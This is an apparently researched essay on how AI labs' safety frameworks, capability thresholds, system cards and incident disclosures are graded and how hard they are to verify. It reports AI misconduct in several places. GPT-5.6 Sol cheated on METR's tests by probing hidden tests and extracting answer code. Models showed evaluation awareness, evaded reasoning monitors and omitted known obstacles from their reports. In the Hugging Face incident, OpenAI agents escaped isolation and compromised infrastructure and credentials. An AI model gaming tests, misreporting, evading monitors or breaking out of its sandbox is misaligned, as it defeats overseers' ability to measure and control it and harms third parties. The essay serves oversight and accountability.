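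The ranks differ because the exercises measure different things. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind on framework content but clearly loses to it everywhere else in the table. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They don't score safety research or model reports, which count in Google DeepMind's favour in other exercises. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on a wide range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

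The closest thing to a repeat test is the frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but had its own panel do the grading. The panel ranked the five companies that both groups assessed in the same order as SaferAI, except that it put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. This is some reassurance about the broad order, but it isn't a clean test of the graders because the documents changed between the two assessments. SaferAI had assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy. By June 2026, when the panel received its evidence, Anthropic had replaced that policy and Google DeepMind had updated its framework.

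Letter grades create another problem, because a tiny difference in score can change the letter. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in its table of results and a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is presumably right, because a C+ begins at 2.3 and the other companies' scores that fall just short of a boundary get the lower letter.

All such scores also go out of date. The Index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect its models' break-in at Hugging Face the following month. AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, a companion site about what companies say about their models' safety, are both projects of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. He last updated them in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. SaferAI updated its public ratings more recently, in July 2026. METR avoids some of these difficulties by describing what the frameworks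 have in common without scoring them, but readers then have to work out for themselves which company is doing better.

### When a company has published nothing

How graders treat missing evidence can affect a score more than anything discussed so far. In the White House study, a zero means either that the documents fell short or that the graders found none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might be keeping a commitment without publishing proof. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They even have a reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since that could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on this subject, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

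Stelling and colleagues also gave zero for anything a framework left out, which is easier to defend because they were grading the text itself. But they didn't score companies that had no framework. Cohere therefore ranks last with 8%, while Mistral, a Seoul signatory that had no framework at the time, isn't ranked.

Another option is to ask the companies. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024 MIT Technology Review wrote to the first seven signatories of the White House commitments, and six answered. The Future of Life Institute sent its nine companies a survey of 35 questions and got five replies. The institute also left out subjects that companies rarely disclose anything about, such as how much they invest in protecting their weights. A company that disclosed nothing about weight security could therefore lose three of 30 points in one scoring exercise but none directly in the institute's.

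A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose graders assess two companies, A and B, on 40 equally weighted criteria. Company A's documents show that it meets 14 and fails 6, and it discloses nothing about the other 20. Company B discloses more, leaving only 6 criteria unresolved.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria shown to be met | 14 | 18 |
| Criteria shown to be unmet | 6 | 16 |
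| Criteria undisclosed | 20 | 6 |
| Score if silence counts as failure | 35% | 45% |
| Score if undisclosed criteria don't count | 70% | 53% |
| Possible range of true compliance | 35% to 85% | 45% to 60% |

If criteria on which Company A discloses nothing count as failures, it scores 14 out of 40, or 35%. But it may meet all 20 of those criteria, which would raise its score to 34, or 85%. The evidence shows only that its true compliance is somewhere between these figures.

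Company B ranks first if the graders count undisclosed criteria as failures and second if they leave those criteria out. The documents can't show which order is right. If each company meets half of its undisclosed criteria, A is ahead by 60% to 52.5%, but if neither meets any, B is ahead. If A meets at least 11 of its 20 undisclosed criteria, it is ahead even if B meets all six of its own. The graders could be sure that B was ahead only if it had shown that it met more than 34 criteria, the most that A could meet.

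Leaving out undisclosed criteria would give companies a reason to hide their failures, even though it may seem fairer to Company A. Under that rule, Company A could have raised its score from 70% to 100% by not disclosing its results on the six criteria it fails. Counting silence as failure encourages disclosure, because a company gains nothing by hiding a failure and gains a point for every success it can document. But it also makes the score a poor estimate of compliance, and people who cite the scores tend to treat them as one.

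The White House scores should therefore be read as minimums. Apple's 13% means that the graders found enough evidence on 4 of 30 indicators, not that Apple broke its word on the other 26. Even as minimums, the scores depend on the companies' honesty. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If some of Company A's 14 successes were reported but never happened, its true compliance could be below 35%.

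A grader could avoid most of the confusion by publishing the three counts separately, as in the first rows of the table. Wang and colleagues released a justification for each of their 480 scores, so someone could probably work out how many zeros were given because a document fell short and how many because the company had published nothing on the point.

### Paperwork and the pressure to disclose

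The main objection to these exercises is that a company could raise its score by hiring someone to write better documents, without making any model safer. A company with careful engineers would score lower than a careless competitor if it published a shorter framework.

Stelling and colleagues largely accept this. They checked whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well for setting a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit even if it then chose an auditor without the necessary expertise or independence. A score based only on the text also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Publishing one would not have changed such a score. The trade publication eWeek cautions in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026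 AI Safety Index* (2026) that even the broader expert grades are "not certifications" of how safely individual models perform.

The White House results may also reflect documentation. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the ten other companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues also found that earlier signatories scored higher, and suspect this is because those companies' practices fit the commitments better. But the forum's members include some of the largest technology companies, which have more resources for publishing, and the forum has issued guidance partly meant to help companies comply with such commitments. Either better conduct or better documentation would produce this gap. Out of a similar concern, SaferAI stopped counting system cards and research papers, which its first ratings had included, because companies differ so much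 in how many they publish.

The argument for scoring is that it presses companies to disclose more, which is useful even if the first result is paperwork. A company can gain a point where it had scored zero by publishing evidence, which journalists, researchers and regulators can then check for mistakes. A written commitment can also acquire legal force. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. They acknowledge that detailed promises may expose companies to liability and consider this part of the purpose. But that risk also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, which works against any pressure from the scores.

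It is uncertain whether the pressure works. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that ranks telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights. The research drew on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This is evidence that scores help campaigners, but only indirect evidence that companies respond to them.

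The AI Safety Index itself gives a mixed picture. Between the winter and summer editions, according to the Future of Life Institute, one of the eight companies graded both times improved its letter grade, four got worse and three stayed the same. Meta, which improved, had published a fuller framework, but deadlines under American and European law were approaching and may have mattered more than its previous D. (The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, so the grades aren't perfectly comparable.)

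The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, took the bottom four. This may be because companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it. It may also be partly an effect of the method, since answers give graders evidence they would otherwise lack, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. xAI had taken part in every earlier edition since the first but did not reply this time. Companies that have already accepted a low grade seem to feel little pressure to explain themselves, so the scores are least informative about the companies whose practices are hardest to observe.

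Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments themselves should require disclosure. Six months after making a commitment, a company would publish a report listing what it did about each part and what it changed as a result. If the White House commitments had required such a report, many indicators would not have been marked undisclosed, and graders could have treated a failure to disclose as a broken promise.

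## Capability tests that give no clear reading against a threshold

Even if a company published every test result, outsiders might still be unable to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Companies differ on how measurable these thresholds are. OpenAI tracks only risks that it considers "measurable" and calls its evaluations for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement "mature". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google concedes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". This is also a regulatory problem, because the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, tells signatories to define levels of risk that "are measurable".

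### From a feared harm to a decision

Nobody can safely test for the harms that thresholds describe, such as a novice using a chatbot to start a pandemic. Evaluators instead choose a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills, and score the model on it. Someone at the company then decides what the score implies about the threshold. Error enters at each step, as OpenAI's assessment of Astra (now GPT-6 Astra) illustrates. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post from 1 September 2026, describes how the company reached its conclusion.

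The harm in this case is a devastating cyberattack. OpenAI's Critical level mainly concerns unknown flaws, but one of its proxies, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A model could do well on ExploitBench without being able to find unknown flaws.

Astra scored 100%, which is hard to interpret because it shows only that the test was too easy to measure the model's limit. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. It therefore built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found two previously unknown flaws. But a test with 20 items gives an imprecise score. If a model solved 15 of them, its true success rate on similar flaws could be anywhere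 from about 51% to 91%.

Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both, and built a browser attack that escaped the built-in protections and an operating system attack that gave an ordinary user full control. These tests come much closer to testing for the harm itself, but someone still had to decide whether the results met the Critical threshold. The post describes success against one browser, one operating system and V8, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI decided that the evidence as a whole was enough, which seems reasonable, and it may have had more evidence than it published. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have accepted all these results and argued that three systems weren't "many".

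Automated AI research is even harder to test, because the thresholds concern how fast a whole company progresses. One proxy is to ask staff how much faster they work, and METR has criticised such a survey at Anthropic.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worry about similar dangers but define their thresholds differently. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google's framework of April 2026 and OpenAI's of April 2025. (In August 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.)

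| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2: can replace scarce world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the production of a threat without human help when connected to equipment | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A lower level covers significant but not severe harm |
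| Cybersecurity | No threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out a novel attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Acceleration: use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

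A result against one company's threshold can't be converted into a result against another's, partly because the baselines differ. METR reports that for its High level in biology, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic uses a world where the best models are those of 2023.

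The companies also measure different quantities. OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps a novice, while Google's threshold is based on expected harm, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die if one succeeded. Suppose a model doubled a novice's chance of building a weapon from one in a million to two in a million. OpenAI might call that meaningful help, but expected harm would hardly rise unless very many people tried. To convert one threshold into the other, someone would have to estimate how many people would try, which no test of a model can measure.

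For automated research, Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. If the computing power used and the efficiency of the methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. A model could reach OpenAI's High level, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, much earlier. A good assistant for every researcher might save a lot of labour without doubling progress, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. Google's acceleration level applies only after a model "has been used" to speed up development, so the same model could cross it at a company that had relied on it heavily but not at one that had just bought access.

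Comparisons over time can fail even within one company. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording described help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is about whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. A model that couldn't do that could still help such a team a lot, so it might have crossed the old threshold and still fall short of the new one.

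InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' values, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Even a reliable perplexity score would not directly show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

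### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR's main measure of autonomy is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way on a set of software tasks and got three very different results.

Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task as cheating. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. On another, it extracted concealed source code containing the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

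| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, and each has a weakness. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the remaining interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the measurement to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds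 for a person barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore get a different time horizon if the testers changed a few sentences.

METR measured an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more precisely. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval is less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for Sol under the standard rule and almost 900 times when Sol's cheating attempts are excluded.

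METR still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This is a sensible approach when a measurement fails, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so METR's independent judgement depended partly on the company it was assessing.

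### Elicitation and evaluation awareness

METR could see that something had gone wrong, but poor elicitation is harder to notice because the model just looks less capable than it is. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that it had left basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

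The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. If a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack worked and try again with little effort, while a failed attempt to grow a virus may waste weeks.

Safeguards can also hide a model's ability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, so testing only the ordinary version might reveal little about what the model can do. For its published V8 results, OpenAI tested a version of Astra with the wider access it planned to offer security defenders.

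Google says that others may put "significantly more effort" into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing risk, and that its evaluations must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does. To judge whether a model has crossed the AI research thresholds, it may therefore use information about its own progress, most of which outsiders can't see.

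Evaluation awareness is also hard to quantify. METR noticed that Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment, but did not report how often. Help Net Security reported a comparison of Claude models based on how often each model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Such counts miss cases where a model recognizes a test but its output doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly notes that cheating is easier to catch when a model's written reasoning states the intention to cheat.

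After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to break into the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to its alignment work, which may well be right, but a model that recognised the trap would have got the same score. OpenAI gave no figure for how often Astra suspected it was being tested.

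METR had warned about this kind of improvement two months earlier. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught it and would presumably catch worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that ordinary pre-release testing can't establish whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

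### A biology trial with 153 novices

Some of these problems disappear if researchers measure what people can do with a model rather than what the model can do alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

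Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive in culture, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

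Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had registered this as their main outcome in advance, and the difference was not statistically significant. But so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A company could therefore describe the same trial as showing no effect or a worrying one, depending on which outcome it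 chose. This is a good reason to register the main outcome in advance.

The trial also shows how much a test's result depends on the choice of proxy. Leading models outperform experts on written biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory they often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The laboratory work is also an imperfect proxy for an attack, because a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and some skilled help, but might not have a well-stocked laboratory. The companies have also released more capable models since the trial, which took place in the summer of 2025.

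Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that made novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed at such a task. This threshold is clearer than any in the table, but the trial still couldn't show whether the models had crossed it. The best estimate is just below 1.5, and the interval extends well above it. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a 40% chance that the true effect exceeds 1.5.

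A trial would need more than 15,000 novices to separate an effect of 1.42 from a threshold of 1.5. The interval would have to be about 11 times narrower, and precision grows only with the square root of the number of participants. Even then, nobody could be sure that the chosen tasks were typical. The existing trial would be enough if the threshold were far from the estimate. For example, it more or less excludes a threefold effect.

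Whether the company must add safeguards therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If it must add them only when the evidence shows an effect above 1.5, it can carry on as before. If it must add them unless the evidence shows an effect below 1.5, it has to add them now.

### When a company can't rule a threshold out

OpenAI took precautions with its model Astra without waiting for proof that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out that level, based on expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days. OpenAI paused some work on the model and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training.

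OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet it. No model had received this designation before, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A "cannot rule out" rule avoids false reassurance by making weak tests a reason for caution. A company that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold can treat the same tests as evidence of safety. OpenAI began strengthening its controls at least 25 days before it said it was confident that Astra had reached Critical.

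But outsiders can't tell when Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI's three statements show when its confidence changed, which may not be when the model changed. An earlier checkpoint could have had the same ability in July, before anyone ran the right test, or Astra could have gained it in August, when OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

The date Astra reached Critical matters for compliance because OpenAI's duties at that level begin during development. On 7 August the company was still putting its stricter controls in place. If Astra had reached Critical by then, OpenAI had spent some time developing a Critical model without them, perhaps without knowing it. If Astra reached Critical in late August, most of the controls may have come first. OpenAI's public statements fit either sequence.

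The rule also needs a standard for how strong the evidence must be to rule out a dangerous ability, since no test can do so with certainty. Without that standard, a cautious company and a careless one could reach opposite decisions from the same results and both claim to follow the rule.

A model reaches Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. A model could therefore reach it without changing, if Google's staff learned something new about the model.

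For its more serious levels, Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, Google must analyse how close the model is to the level and prepare a response. An alert tied to a test score would be easier to check than a judgement about what the company can rule out. But Google may also base an alert on expert opinion, and it can adjust the alert if it decides that the model is still far from the level.

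OpenAI has since introduced a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. If OpenAI published the date and outcome of each review, outsiders could at least tell when the company first had doubts about a model and which safeguards were in place at the time.

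## What companies report about their internal tests and incidents

Outsiders learn how a company tested a model mainly from documents the company writes itself. To judge the tests, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the company tested, which safeguards were on, how long the testers had, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

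### What a test report needs to contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that covers most of these points, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version applies only to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological abilities, though they expect much of it to apply to cybersecurity and automated research too. The standard covers only how tests are reported, so a company could meet every criterion even if the test itself was poor.

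Which checkpoint is tested matters because a model's abilities change during training. According to thezvi, the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This mismatch does little harm because the test overstates the released model's abilities. If the tested version had been weaker, the results would have been falsely reassuring.

Safeguards can change a score even more. According to Help Net Security, when Fable 5.2's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. A test of Fable on hacking tasks would therefore measure Opus 4.8 part of the time. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Readers can interpret this gap because Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5's safeguards were off. McCaslin and colleagues warn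 against reporting only results with safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

A statement that testers failed to break a safeguard means little unless it includes how many hours they spent trying. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to build its jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. STREAM also requires the company to report how long it had to interpret the results before deployment. Staff would have little chance to act on results that arrived the night before a launch.

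STREAM's hardest requirement is that a company state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove its overall conclusion wrong, and whether it registered these conditions in advance. Otherwise the company can find a reason to dismiss almost any score after seeing it. The company should also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. Readers could then tell whether its own experts thought the decision was close.

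### Checking one system card

The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, gives the company's conclusions on two of its thresholds. The table compares these conclusions with the list above.

| What a reader needs | Novel biological weapons (CB-2) | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Claude Opus 5.5, no checkpoint named | Claude Opus 5.5, no checkpoint named |
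| Safeguards during the tests | Not given | Not given |
| Time and elicitation | Not given | Not given |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Improvement on weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, which it doesn't list | Ability to substitute for its researchers, or a sustained doubling of the pace of development caused by AI |
| Comparison | Differs "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 |
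| Outside testing | Not mentioned | Consistent with the conclusion, tester not named |

A short summary can't include every method, and STREAM is meant for whole reports, so the three rows of missing details are forgivable. (Anthropic does mention in the summary that it switched off the extra safeguards it uses in production for a different set of tests, in which the model worked as an agent.) The row on what would have changed the conclusion is more important, because a summary should connect the company's evidence with its decision. Anthropic gives a condition for automated research that a reader could in principle check, but for biology it relies on a comparison with an earlier model and on weaknesses that a reader has to look up elsewhere.

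Judging each model against the last one is reasonable when the changes are small, but many small changes can add up and carry a model past a threshold. In a review of Mythos 5.2, thezvi doubted that Anthropic's method would show in advance when a later model would reach the CB-2 threshold.

OpenAI's newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), makes the connection between tests and thresholds easier to follow. It puts the evaluations used to assess the High and Critical levels in biology in separate sections from what the company calls "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which tests counted towards the decision.

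OpenAI also reported several unfavorable results, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. The version tested therefore matters, because a jailbreak result from before the adjustment applies to a model that OpenAI didn't release.

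### From missing cards to revised ones

In 2025, critics often complained that a model card was missing, as with Grok 4, or lacked basic information. McCaslin and colleagues found that the reports companies did publish often omitted basic details of method, and that some companies altered public benchmarks without clearly explaining how. For its o3 model, OpenAI made a multiple-choice biology test open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders need the details of such changes to interpret the new scores.

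By the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing detailed cards with their main releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day of the model's release, and includes sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Its chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning runs from page 43 to around page 70. Earlier that year, thezvi had called OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" next to Anthropic's in *GPT 5.5*.

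Companies also change cards after publication, which is a newer difficulty. OpenAI (2026) amended the Astra card on 22 September to add an appendix with the model's results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations. It amended the card again a week later to cover a new product built on the model. Anthropic revised its card for Claude Opus 4.6 at least twice in February 2026. One edit changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic said it was restoring the wording of the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card. The word "frontier" still narrows the commitment, so someone who had saved only the first version would hold Anthropic to a broader promise than it says it meant to make.

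Readers can notice these changes because both companies logged them. Anyone judging compliance should therefore cite a dated version of the card, as with the framework.

### Models the public never sees

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. The White House commitments also tied public reporting to new releases. This made sense when the main fear was misuse by customers, because a model that only employees can use would be little help to a terrorist, but it makes much less sense for misalignment or automated research. A model that speeds up AI research does so as soon as the company's own researchers start using it, and a model that acts against instructions could do more damage inside the company, close to the company's code and computers, than in a customer's chat window.

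OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording doesn't rule out that a model used only inside OpenAI had reached it earlier. If one had, the public would have learned of it from the system card for a different model, after OpenAI's researchers had already used the internal one.

Companies have started to fill this gap. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 both have a section on internal deployment, though the one in the Astra card is less than a page long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints among the steps the company took to secure internal work on the model. Thezvi interprets the GPT-6.2 section to mean that OpenAI controls internal use with measures similar to those for outside users.

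Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a model identified only as Model 2, describes the review a model goes through before internal deployment, and includes an appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use. Because risk reports follow a calendar rather than a release schedule, they can cover models that never go on sale. But staff can use a model for months before the next report comes out.

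The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". Such a rule would help, but it would apply too late if the tests themselves are dangerous. It might not have covered the model behind the worst incident of the summer, which got out while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI described it as a research model that it didn't intend for production.

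### Incidents as evidence

Incidents show whether safeguards work in unplanned conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, several models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the main cause was a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol.

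The public account of this incident came out in pieces, and the dates show why disclosure delays are hard to judge.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training use unauthorised message boards | From May | Unclear | 5 August |
| An agent gets administrator access to an internal system | 26 June | Unclear | By 26 August |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
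| Agents compromise credentials on four other platforms | During the same incident | Unclear | After 21 July, in an update |

OpenAI seems to have acted quickly on the attack itself once it understood what had happened. It collected a copy of the agents' message board on 20 July and published its first statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). But The Decoder counts at least a week between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), after an internal investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its models had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

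The earlier events took much longer to become public. OpenAI described the message boards from training at a security conference on 5 August, at least nine weeks after the boards first appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

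A requirement to disclose an incident within a set number of days after discovering it would have helped little here, because OpenAI could have complied even if it noticed nothing for weeks. Anthropic's 30-day clause on internal models has the same weakness. Such a requirement is much stronger if the company must also monitor its models well enough to discover incidents, and must publish both when each incident happened and when it was discovered.

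The number of incidents a company reports is, on its own, a poor measure of its safety. Better monitoring finds more incidents, so the company that reports the most may have looked hardest. Anthropic, for instance, could not report the eleven-month gap in its classifiers until someone at the company noticed it. Incidents with an outside victim are also more likely to become public, since the victim may report them. The message boards had no outside victim in May, and the public might never have heard of them without the later attack. In October, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity over recent months and notifying organisations the agents had affected.

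OpenAI argues in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the attack as unsafe. If this is right, it is good news for customers, but it also means that OpenAI was testing some of its most capable cyber models without a working protection it already had. Testers need to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but they could keep a separate monitor running on its actions.

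### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of it. The account is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report (Fortune, 2026), but it covers much less of what happened.

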